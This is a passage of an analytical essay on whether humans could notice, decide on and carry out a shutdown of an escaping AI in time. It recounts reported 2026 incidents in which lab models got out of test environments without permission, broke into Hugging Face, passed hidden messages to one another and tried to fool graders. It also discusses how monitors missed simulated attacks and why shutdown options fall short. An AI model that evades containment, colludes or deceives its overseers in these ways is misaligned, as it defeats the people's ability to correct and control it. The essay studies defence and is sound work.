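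The PaperCut campaign shows the effect on the attacker's side. At one point the agents stopped to ask for permission to continue, and GreyNoise's next recorded event came almost five minutes later. At the pace of their first 26 seconds the following morning, the agents could have made more than 100 break-ins in that time. The timeline has no events between 21.00 and 07.00 UTC, possibly because the attacker was asleep. If the agents spent those ten hours waiting, even infinitely fast agents would have launched the main campaign less than eight hours earlier. An AI acting for itself would not have had to wait overnight for a person.

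Defenders also have to wait, probably for a larger share of their task. They have to test an update, find a time when they can restart a hospital's computers, and persuade thousands of other organisations to do the same. Suppose both sides have an AI that thinks 50 times faster than a person, but the attacker spends 5 per cent of its task waiting and the defender spends half. The attacker's work speeds up 14.5 times and the defender's only about twice, so the attacker's work speeds up more than seven times as much. These shares are guesses, but an attacker that can practise on its own copy of a program has little to wait for until the real attack begins. Defenders can reduce their own waiting with automatic updates and temporary filters like CrowdSec's.

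The formula covers only how soon one task finishes, but many tasks can run at once. Hundreds of agents can wait for hundreds of servers at the same time, which is how PaperCut's attacker reached so many organisations in a day and a half. Running many copies of an AI can therefore let an attack reach far more targets, even when faster thinking would hardly shorten it.

The people containing an AI can gain time to respond, because they control how quickly its actions take effect. If they hold every outgoing action for an hour and allow only one at a time, the AI can complete at most 24 a day, however fast it thinks. This delay would make the AI useless for many jobs, and it would give no protection unless a person or another program spent the hour checking what the AI was about to do.

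## Could people notice, decide and recover in time?

Whether people can stop a fast attack also depends on their response time, which is the time they take to notice it, decide what to do and act.

Suppose an AI begins to misuse a company's systems and will do serious harm after 12 hours. Staff notice after two hours, managers and lawyers take 24 hours to agree on a shutdown, and engineers need six hours to carry it out. The shutdown is complete at hour 32, which is 20 hours too late.

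A perfect alarm would save two hours and an instant shutdown would save six, but neither would be enough. With this alarm and these engineers, the company has to decide within four hours. It could do so with a pre-authorised response, a countermeasure that somebody has approved in advance so it can start without a fresh decision. Staff then only have to check that the alarm meets the agreed conditions, which might take ten minutes.

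| | Noticing | Deciding | Acting | Complete at | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary response | 2 hours | 24 hours | 6 hours | Hour 32 | No |
| With a perfect alarm | 0 | 24 hours | 6 hours | Hour 30 | No |
| With an instant shutdown | 2 hours | 24 hours | 0 | Hour 26 | No |
| Pre-authorised response | 2 hours | 10 minutes | 6 hours | About hour 8 | Yes |
| Pre-authorised response, slow alarm | 8 hours | 10 minutes | 6 hours | About hour 14 | No |

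The example makes deciding the slow part. In the escapes of 2026, the slow part was noticing.

### How long the laboratories took

OpenAI's models first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A team inside the company saw some of this activity at about the same time, but the people responsible for incident response did not grasp its significance. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the test responsible. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it, according to OpenAI's accompanying technical report. A week later the models' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI cleaned up and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

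The models were out again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended. Hugging Face had ended it without OpenAI's help, two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

Anthropic took longer to notice its incidents but less time to stop its tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incidents to April. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, Anthropic began to review 141,006 past test runs. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. SecurityWeek later reported a fourth.

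| | Noticing | Stopping the tests | What took longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, second escape | 11 days | About a day | Shutting down every version of the models involved, ten days after the alert |
| Anthropic | About three months | The same day | Telling the affected organisations, four days |

Both companies could have noticed sooner with the tools they had. For three months, Anthropic missed what had happened because nobody had looked. When it did look, it found out in a day. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight.

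Monitors also miss some attacks, and a pre-authorised response can't help if no alarm goes off. Anthropic tested its own monitors on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitors never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only eight on all ten tries, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

An automatic response worked in one of Anthropic's incidents. A model had put a harmful file on a public site where programmers share software, and the site's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then 15 computers had run it. Anthropic's staff did not learn of the incident until the July review.

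### Agreeing to pull the plug

Once OpenAI and Anthropic understood what was happening, each could stop its own tests without asking anyone's permission. Deciding to stop an AI is much harder when it runs on computers that belong to many owners, or when many people rely on it.

Sabien argues in an essay for MIRI that this makes "we can just shut it down" a "fabricated option", meaning something physically possible that nobody should expect to happen. Sabien imagines a small team of researchers who discover a threat to humanity's existence and find that turning off the internet for three days would remove it. The equipment could be switched off, but no authority has the trust of both left and right, or of leaders in America, Europe, Russia and China. No matter how many scientists and generals supported the plan, its opponents could wreck it, because it would require everybody to act at once.

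When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered a small-scale version of this, cutting off the whole country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said it would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights instead. Even the two-minute shutdown would not have required anyone to believe in a disputed threat or any foreign government to agree.

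This is weak evidence about emergencies, since people will put up with far more to avert a disaster than to honour an inventor. Sabien replies that they will do so only if they believe in the disaster, and that it is hard to convince them when the remedy itself kills people. The 2003 blackout in New York and beyond lasted 29 hours and may have killed up to 90 people. The 2021 Texas grid failure killed about 700.

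Switching AI off also becomes harder to justify as people come to depend on it. Suppose a hospital saves 100 lives a week, and 200 once it starts using AI. Turning the AI off would return the hospital to a level everyone recently thought acceptable, but it would now look like killing 100 patients a week. Competition also discourages caution. If two investment firms have equally good AIs but only one has people check every trade, the other will make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earn much more.

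The strength of Sabien's argument depends on how many parties have to agree. If each has an 80 per cent chance of deciding in time, independently of the others, one company acting alone will usually do so, but the chance that ten governments all will is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Real governments influence one another, which could make the figure higher or lower. A company testing an AI on its own computers can act alone, but if the AI had already spread, many governments would have to agree.

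Even a few people in one room may be unable to decide what to do if they don't know who is attacking them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. If it was China, the players wanted to mobilise in case China moved against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted China in a coalition against them, and if it was an AI acting alone, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They could not prepare to fight China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

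In the story, the players learned a week later that AI agents were responsible. RAND scripted that delay, so it is not evidence of how long it takes to identify an attacker. But the players' confusion was realistic. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it announced its break-in on 16 July 2026. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and took another three days to find evidence that its models were involved.

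RAND's players were uncertain who the attacker was, so they looked for measures that would be right in any case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. These measures are good candidates for approval in advance. The players also wanted to shut down selected systems, but thought the government was poorly equipped to do so and had not planned for it.

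### Deciding in advance

Stock exchanges already let computers make some emergency decisions. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes and then largely recovered, in what became known as the flash crash. At 2:45:28 p.m., computers at the exchange operator CME automatically stopped trading for five seconds in E-Mini futures, which are contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index.

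CME Group (2010) says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, which led to the recovery. CME was praising its own system, but the regulators broadly agreed. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports their finding that the pressure to sell eased after the pause and prices then steadied. But the automated selling program that the regulators blamed for the crash kept running until 2.51, while a second crisis was breaking out elsewhere in the market.

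CME could act because it had settled the rule beforehand, when there was time to argue about it. No committee could have met in five seconds. This partly answers Sabien, since institutions that could never agree during an emergency may be able to agree in advance. But they will agree more readily if a mistake would do little harm. An unnecessary five-second pause would barely affect traders, whereas an unnecessary three-day shutdown of the internet would itself be a disaster.

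False alarms can easily outnumber real ones. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed belonged to its three incidents. A monitor that caught all six but wrongly flagged one harmless run in 1,000 would raise about 147 alarms, 141 of them false. Pausing at every alarm would be worthwhile only if missing one of the six runs did more than 23.5 times as much harm as an unnecessary pause (141 ÷ 6). A company testing its own models should easily meet that condition, but the operator of a national power grid would need a far more reliable alarm or a far worse threat to justify pausing every time.

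Under OpenAI's new rule, when monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, before the rule, staff let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. They would now have to justify continuing. Spending half an hour on each of 141 false alarms would take about 70 hours, which is manageable for a large company. The greater danger is that someone who has dismissed 140 alarms will dismiss the next one too quickly. OpenAI eventually wants to fully automate shutdowns for severe problems.

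Another way to reduce the harm from a mistaken stop is to halt less of the system. Axios describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that can halt a single request, one session, one AI agent or, in an emergency, a customer's whole account. Staff can justify using the smaller stops on weaker evidence, and therefore sooner.

A more ambitious idea is to make "off" the default. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid operating licence. If the people in charge could not agree to renew the licence, the AI would stop, so the deadlock Sabien expects would favour safety. Countries would first have to agree to put the mechanism into all the most advanced chips, and designers would have to make it much harder to bypass. Reaching that agreement could take years, but countries could do it before an attack began.

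### Measures of last resort

A quick decision helps only if people can carry it out. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, RAND scientist Vermeer (2025) examined three options the United States might use, alone and at short notice, against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened human survival. Vermeer found serious problems with all three.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would strongly affect only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them, with an unknown wait between explosions. Ordinary buildings would shield much of the equipment inside, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. People would also lose power and communications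 that they might need more than the AI did.

Shutting down the internet would be slow and incomplete, because its designers built it to keep working when parts of it fail. The most accessible target might be the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are headquartered on US territory. But many other computers keep copies of the records, so most look-ups would take about a day to start failing. That delay alone would be too long for the company in the example, which had 12 hours to spare. An AI might also be able to use the numerical addresses directly. Vermeer thinks it would be physically impossible to disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to help, although disabling the busiest junctions could disrupt most of the traffic.

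The remaining option, sending other AI programs to hunt the rogue one, is still speculative. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread, and that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis. The most important step is to prevent the situation from arising.

The study leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, so its pessimistic conclusions do not apply to an AI that is still in one building. But it suggests that defenders need to act before any harm occurs, because once an AI has copied itself to computers its owner does not control, cheap and precise responses may no longer work, and the alternatives are slow, destructive and uncertain.

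### Failures that allow no second try

OpenAI and Anthropic responded late but were able to repair their systems and try again. In a one-try problem, a bad enough failure removes that chance. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that controlling an artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a one-try problem, and that people repeatedly persuade themselves otherwise.

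Yudkowsky's first example is Viking 1, a spacecraft that NASA landed on Mars. After six years there, its battery began to fail. Nobody could go and repair it, but engineers had anticipated problems and designed the lander to accept new software by radio. On 11 November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact, so it couldn't correct the mistake.

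An emergency shutdown can fail in a similar way if it relies on the affected systems. Some of RAND's players worried that the AI would have compromised the telephone and data networks they needed to coordinate a response, and wanted separate communications they could trust. Some also suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines. The concern is realistic, since by 19 July OpenAI's models had gained administrator access to part of the company's research systems.

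The plan behind the Maginot Line failed because its makers misjudged the attacker's speed. France began building the line in 1929 to prevent Germany from winning before French troops could move into position. Fortifying every border was too expensive, and the planners thought the dense forest of the Ardennes would slow an invader. In Yudkowsky's account, they expected a crossing to take at least three days and probably a week, which would leave plenty of time to bring up troops. They also disregarded some war games that suggested the Germans might get through.

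In May 1940 the German army crossed the forest quickly, protected by its aircraft, and France fell. The French had thought about response time but overestimated how long they would have. The company with the pre-authorised response could make the same mistake. It finishes shortly after hour 8, which is in time if the harm comes at hour 12 but too late if it comes at hour 7. Defenders who estimate an attacker's speed from past attacks therefore need a generous margin, particularly if the attacker is new.

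Yudkowsky's central claim is that a whole contest can allow only one try even if its parts allow many. France could lose some of its many engagements with German soldiers without losing the war, but it could lose the war only once. Similarly, a new shoe company can make many prototypes, but it usually gets only one chance to succeed as a business before the money runs out. It is a fallacy to infer that a whole undertaking is recoverable because the mistakes along the way are.

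Gradual change does not guarantee a second chance. The German army entered France one battalion at a time, but the French could not rebuild the Maginot Line before the next battalion arrived. Before the war, the French had built fortifications and reformed their army, among other measures, and Yudkowsky counts all of these as a single try.

The failures of 2026 were reversible. Containing a less capable AI is a one-try problem only if the AI could do something irreversible after escaping, such as spreading so widely that no one could remove it.

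### How much carries over

People can learn from earlier failures that they survive, and several critics think Yudkowsky gives this too little weight. They were replying to a list of arguments he published in 2022, but readers discussed their replies again beneath the 2026 essay. In "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that people must get a first critical try right. But he says Yudkowsky moves from this to a different claim, that nobody can learn anything about the problem from experiments and failures beforehand. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly writes in "On first critical tries in AI alignment" that "you do still get to learn from non-existential failures".

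Yudkowsky accepts that earlier experience is useful. The Mars Observer mission came close to succeeding because NASA had learned a great deal from previous missions. But NASA lost contact with the spacecraft three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel vapour that had leaked and built up over 11 months in zero gravity, conditions that no test on Earth would have reproduced exactly.

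He expects the gap between test and reality to be much wider for AI. People can safely experiment only on AIs that cannot defeat them, and such an AI knows that it cannot if it reasons correctly. Similarly, lending someone ten dollars does not reveal whether they would steal a billion, because they can work out which sum is worth stealing.

Sam Marks, another of the critics, replied in the discussion beneath Yudkowsky's essay. He agrees there will be critical tries, but thinks work on weaker AIs can substantially change the chance of catastrophe. How much it helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use that time, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones. Another commenter concluded that the two sides really disagree about how much of what people learn from weaker AIs will still apply to stronger ones.

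Suppose a plan starts with 20 unknown flaws, and earlier failures reveal some of them. Each flaw that remains at the critical try has a 10 per cent chance of being fatal, independently of the others. If r flaws remain, the chance of surviving is 0.9ʳ.

| Share of flaws revealed beforehand | Flaws remaining | Chance of surviving the critical try |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 12% |
| 50% | 10 | 35% |
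| 75% | 5 | 59% |
| 90% | 2 | 81% |
| 95% | 1 | 90% |

Revealing half the flaws nearly triples the chance of survival, which supports Marks's view that preparation matters a lot. Failure is still more likely than success, as Yudkowsky would expect. If ten of the flaws could appear only in an AI strong enough to win, no amount of experience with weaker AIs would raise the chance of survival above 35 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Yudkowsky's historical examples show that too little experience can carry over, but not how much will carry over with AI.

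The incidents of 2026 give some support to each side. In its clean-up in early July, OpenAI closed the routes that staff had found, but the people in charge had not understood that the models were passing messages to one another. The models were soon doing so again, and were back on the internet the day after tests resumed. OpenAI learned much more from this second failure. It interrupted part of its training to strengthen its defences, and in late August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. Anthropic learned from OpenAI's failure within days, but it had not noticed its own incidents in April and so had learned nothing from them.

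Some of these lessons should carry over better than others. Isolating a test system from the internet helps regardless of what the AI inside it wants. Reading a model's reasoning is less dependable. It worked so well in OpenAI's later analysis partly because the models had written down what they were doing, including their attempts to cheat. OpenAI found that the models had tried to fool the automatic graders but saw little sign that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. An AI working against the people containing it would have good reason to deceive them.

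## From hacking software to defeating a human plan

Most of the evidence on how fast an AI can find and use flaws comes from software. The transfer premise is that an AI could do this just as fast against plans that involve people and institutions. The strong conclusion depends on this premise more than on any other, because almost every plan relies on people at some point.

### What software gives a searcher

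An attacker that practises on its own copy of a commercial program can try as often as it likes and see the result of each attempt within seconds. If an attempt breaks the copy, the attacker restores it and continues from the same point.

An attacker needs far fewer tries if it can resume from the point where it failed instead of starting over. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, and the attacker has an even chance of getting each one right. If it can save its progress after every success, it needs an average of two tries per step, or 20 in all. If every mistake sends it back to the beginning, it needs an average of 2,046. For k steps that each succeed with probability p, the two averages are k/p and (p⁻ᵏ − 1)/(1 − p). With 20 steps and the same even chance, they are 40 and about 2.1 million.

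Attacks on people are harder to rehearse than attacks on software, because people remember. An employee who has had one strange phone call will be more suspicious of the next, so testing a human plan also changes it.

| | A server's access rules | A company's emergency procedure | A country's defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the plan | Usually possible for the software, though not always for the settings | Possible for the document, but not for the staff | Impossible |
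| Practising in private | Unlimited | Only in simulation, since a test on the real staff may alert them | Only in war games and other simulations |
| Learning the result | Seconds | Hours or days | Weeks to years |
| Trying again | Easy | Possible, against warier people | Rarely possible |
| Changes in the meantime | When somebody installs an update | With each new shift and each false alarm | All the time, partly in response to the attacker |

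The company in the middle column may be more exposed than it appears. It has only one emergency procedure, but thousands of other companies have similar ones, and an attacker that fails against one company can use what it learned on the next, as fraudsters do. A country has far fewer near-copies, and so does a laboratory's plan for containing an AI. Simulation can partly make up for the shortage of similar targets, as the French war games about the Ardennes showed.

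### Short goals and long ones

The fullest argument that skill at hacking would not transfer to defeating human plans is in Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. Although they wrote it in the days of GPT-3, they expected AI to surpass people at many technical jobs, including hacking. They also accepted for the sake of argument that somebody would build a powerful AI with long-term goals.

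A goal is short-term, in their sense, if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with writing a program to a specification, designing a bridge or winning a game of chess. A long-term goal, such as maximising a company's value over ten years, requires a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until it has run its course. Taking over the world is a long-term goal, since it might mean founding companies, winning election campaigns in several countries and building laboratories without anyone noticing.

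A hostile AI with such a goal would face people equipped with powerful AI tools that have only short-term goals. To be sure of winning, it would need a large advantage over people and their tools combined, and that advantage would have to come from better long-range planning. Barak and Edelman doubt that planning can give it that advantage, because the future of a complicated system soon becomes unpredictable for people and AIs alike.

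Suppose small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would then add only about 20 days of useful prediction, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. After that, the best model would do no better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect companies and countries to behave similarly, because they contain many hard-to-predict people who keep reacting to one another.

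Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army entrance tests. Men who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and future doctors about 1.2. The executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick thinking were the key to leading a large organisation, companies would choose their leaders from the top 0.1 per cent. This is decent evidence about people, but the scores cover a narrow range of ability, and we can infer little from them about a planner that has read nearly everything and can run as thousands of copies.

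Barak and Edelman imagine two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and managers could then check whether market share rose. An AI chief executive might pursue a strategy like a queen sacrifice in chess, justified only by a vast tree of moves and replies. The board would have to follow it blindly for years, and chance events would probably spoil it before it succeeded.

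People with short-term tools could simulate the effects of their decisions, write software with proofs of security, and monitor other AIs. They could also borrow good ideas from a cleverer system, because checking an explanation is usually easier than discovering it.

Training is a further obstacle. If an AI learns whether it did well only after a long series of actions, and any action can lead to a dead end, its chance of learning anything falls exponentially with the length of the series. AlphaZero avoided this problem because a chess program can return to an earlier position and try something else, just as an attacker can save progress when hacking software.

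Barak and Edelman's argument is persuasive about an AI that has to manage a takeover over many years, but much less reassuring about one that only has to get past a human plan, because they count hacking among the things AI will do well. One reader commented that an AI needs only one superior strategy, so the essay would have to rule out every such strategy. That is a fair complaint about the confident title, but the essay presents its claims only as more likely true than false.

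### Trial and error

The forum post *Contra EY* disputes Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI designs microscopic machines, tricks people into making them and kills everybody at once. It argues that the AI would have to succeed on its first attempt at something people achieve only through long experimentation. The Wright brothers needed four years to build a working aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. Moderna made the first batch of its Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists read the virus's genetic sequence, but that was 36 years after researchers first synthesised the type of molecule it uses.

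The AI would also depend on human labor. Even a pencil requires loggers, graphite miners, rubber growers, and the ships and railways that connect them. To outlive humanity, an AI would first need to replace all of these people. The author estimates that this would take at least 30 years, during which people could still turn against it.

Commenters disputed the 30-year figure. One pointed out that many of the historical delays happened because few people were working on the problem or because the right materials did not exist yet. Another thought humanity would have less than a year once an AI could plan as well as most accountants, and promised a detailed explanation, but apparently deactivated the account before publishing it. Neither estimate has much evidence behind it. A handful of famous inventions can show that new technology tends to develop slowly, but not how long an AI with willing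 human help would take to develop it.

The objection applies to an AI that has to invent something, rather than one that uses an existing flaw. It is also weaker against an AI that doesn't care about its own survival, because such an AI needs no supply chain. The author considers this case and replies that people can already do whatever such an AI could do quickly. This is true but not very comforting, since people have sometimes come close to disaster without AI.

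### Other people

Adam Elkus makes a related objection in "AI Can't Beat Stupid," a 2023 essay in *The New Atlantis*. The military theorist Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for everything that goes wrong when a plan is put into practice. Elkus complains that in stories about AI takeovers, only the humans suffer from friction. The AI in these stories bribes, blackmails and persuades people, and they do as it wishes.

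Vladimir Putin had far more power over people than an AI on a server would, yet his plan for invading Ukraine in 2022 failed. He depended on informants, spies and officers who told him what he wanted to hear. An AI that worked through people would also meet liars and opportunists, and much of its data would be fake. Uber and Lyft drivers, who are managed by software, have already colluded to trick it into raising prices. Elkus grants that none of this decisively refutes the stories of AI takeover.

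Friction does most harm to whoever needs many people to follow orders, so it hurts an invader much more than a burglar. At the Louvre, friction among the defenders helped the thieves. Similarly, in Elkus's other main example, American public health officials failed to get people to wear masks during the pandemic, although nobody had to outwit them. His objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI could run a country, but it is an equally good reason to doubt that a country's plan for stopping an AI would work as written.

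### A few short steps

Defenders of the transfer premise can accept most of what Barak and Edelman say about prediction. An attacker that can see what has happened and adjust does not need to predict events months ahead. It may need only a few steps, each with what Barak and Edelman would call a short-term goal, such as obtaining a password or keeping an alarm from reaching the right person.

This reply works best for the server, and fairly well for the emergency procedure if the attack ends before the managers have met. It works poorly for a country, which can lose a great deal and carry on fighting. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) point out in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that there are many degrees of power between being powerless and being able to take over the world. They place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, since nobody could easily switch it off but it could not easily conquer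 anyone.

Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* draws the line between software and society in a similar place. It describes an attack in which intruders took over a phone when it merely processed an image. It expects more surprises of that kind in anything a computer can simulate efficiently, such as code or games, but not in politics. For example, it does not believe an AI could start a civil war in Brazil by throwing cupcakes at a puppy a few days earlier. Nintil still thinks that an AI, given time, could threaten humanity without such tricks or mysterious powers of persuasion. It imagines an AI equivalent to a company the size of Google whose staff think 100 times faster than normal, forget nothing and share their thoughts directly.

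Another reply is that people can predict who will win without predicting how. Nintil discusses this idea under the name "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Chess ratings make it precise. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 200 rating points gives an expected score of 76 per cent and a lead of 400 gives 91 per cent, and the formula uses no information about the moves. But ratings summarise games the players have already played under the same rules. Nobody has a comparable record of AIs playing against governments or containment plans. Predicting the winner there requires assuming that skill at other things carries over, which the transfer premise was supposed to establish.

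### Chess without a rook

An ordinary chess game is also a poor model because both sides start with equal forces. People defending a plan usually begin with more money, equipment and legal authority than the attacker. Odds games, in which the stronger player starts with pieces missing, are a better test of how far skill can make up for starting with fewer resources.

The volunteers behind the free chess program Leela have trained special versions of it for such games. The table combines results from Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The performance rating is the strength that Leela's results imply when it plays with the handicap. A grandmaster usually has a rating of at least 2500.

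| Date | Leela's handicap | Time for each human player | Opponents | Result for Leela | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses | Not given |
| February to December 2025 | A rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses | 2909 |
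| 29 November 2025 | A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 strong club players and masters, average rating 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses | 2321 |
| March 2026 | Its queen, for the opponent's knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Masters and grandmasters, over 400 games | Ahead against everyone except grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, who won 20–14 | 2582 |

Leela scored 22 points out of 31, or 71 per cent. Under the formula, a player with a rating lead of about 155 points would expect that score, so Leela's rating for November 2025 is 2166 plus 155, or 2321.

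These results support the claim that a much stronger player can overcome a large disadvantage, and that people can know this in advance without being able to guess the moves. They also show how much extra thinking time helps the human players. By the formula, a human rated 2600 would score on average about 14 per cent of the points against Leela without its rook in the fast games, but about 83 per cent in the slow ones. Leela kept to its usual fast pace in the slow games, so only the humans had more time. The comparison is rough because the two sets of games had different human opponents, and many in the slow games were teenagers whose ratings probably lagged behind their skill.

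The five people who won in November 2025 simplified the position until their extra rook decided the game. They had to play almost perfectly, and a leading chess program rated every winner's accuracy at 97 per cent or more. Leela played to keep the board complicated until its opponent slipped. If the lesson carries over to security, plans with few parts have an advantage.

But chess has almost everything that makes software easy to attack. Leela has the exact rules and the full board position, and it can practise without limit. Its opponents can't add pieces, ask a colleague for help or switch Leela off. An AI in a sealed test environment may start at a far greater disadvantage than a missing rook, and the people it is up against can shut it down.

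### Longer and noisier contests

Some recent studies remove one or more of these advantages. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) reports tournaments of a game in which two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states without seeing the other's plan. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it. No division is best against everyone, so a player has to guess what others will do. The strategies dated from autumn 2025. In the last tournament, 207 strategies from people and 207 from language models all played one another. People took the top ten places and won 4.63 states per match on average, against 4.37 for the models. More than a quarter of the models' strategies divided the trips almost equally, compared with 7 per cent of the people's.

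The averages don't show how widely the models differed. People's strategies earned about 238 points on average, calculated from the published scores, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's earned 294 and GPT-5's earned 277. The best models of the time therefore beat the typical volunteer but lost to the best volunteers.

Nobody in that tournament could learn from earlier rounds. Where players meet the same opponent repeatedly, AI does better. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against simple programs with fixed patterns, and found the patterns sooner. Neither people nor models managed to exploit the most complex programs. This fits the idea that AI gains most where it gets quick feedback against an opponent that doesn't change.

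Running a business gives slower and less reliable feedback than hacking software does. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, June 2026) put 16 models in charge of a simulated software company for 500 days. Each model started with $1 million and had to set prices, buy advertising and fund research without being told what customers wanted, while a competitor responded to its improvements. Each model had three runs, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any run with more than $1 million.

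| | Best final balance | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
| Simple fixed rules | $15.8 million | Not applicable |

A short set of fixed rules beat them all. The researchers had chosen those rules by trying many versions in the simulator and keeping the best, while each model had to manage the company as events unfolded, so the result supports Barak and Edelman less strongly than it first appears to. The length of the task was not the only difficulty, since no model made a profit in a 50-day version. The task became much easier when the researchers removed the competitor in tests with one of the weaker models.

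No people took part in that experiment, so it cannot show whether a human manager would have done better. The same is true of a contest that Andon Labs, an AI testing company, ran in mid-2026. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), three models ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another under false names. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. The models could evidently make and break deals with one another.

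Forecasting is the best direct test of the claim about unpredictability, and AI has nearly caught up with people at it. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compared a team of AI systems with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions about events in the first months of 2026. The AI team scored −1.25, where zero means equal accuracy, and the difference could easily have been chance. It had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals, taken individually, still beat every AI system.

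In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and estimated how they would do now. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the systems were being compared with a snapshot of past human performance. It had already noted in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that most of the questions with known answers were about the near future.

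If AI only matches people at short-range prediction, that is consistent with both sides of the argument. If people and machines are approaching the limit of what anyone can predict, AI should level off not far above the best humans, as Barak and Edelman would expect. If AI's scores keep climbing well past those of the best humans on questions that take years to settle, the limit was further away than Barak and Edelman thought.

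Military exercises come closest to the third plan in the comparison, but they have mostly measured planning speed. In a US Air Force experiment in 2025, human staff produced three plans of attack in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that not all of the AI's plans would have worked. Results improved in the next experiment, where the best system took less than a minute and 97 per cent of its plans were viable, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. Neither experiment tested the plans against an enemy who fought back.

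In November 2025, defence attachés from NATO countries played through an Arctic crisis against an AI in the role of Russia. According to the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), the organisers were testing whether the AI could behave like a believable state, not who would win. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes simulated nuclear crises played by AI models. War on the Rocks (2026) objects that games between models may reveal how models behave but offer little insight into conflicts that people control. None of these exercises has an AI trying for months to defeat a defence whose human members can change the plan, call for help and cut off the AI's computers. The evidence that skill at hacking software transfers to defeating human plans is therefore weakest for the largest plans.

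## When the defenders have AI too

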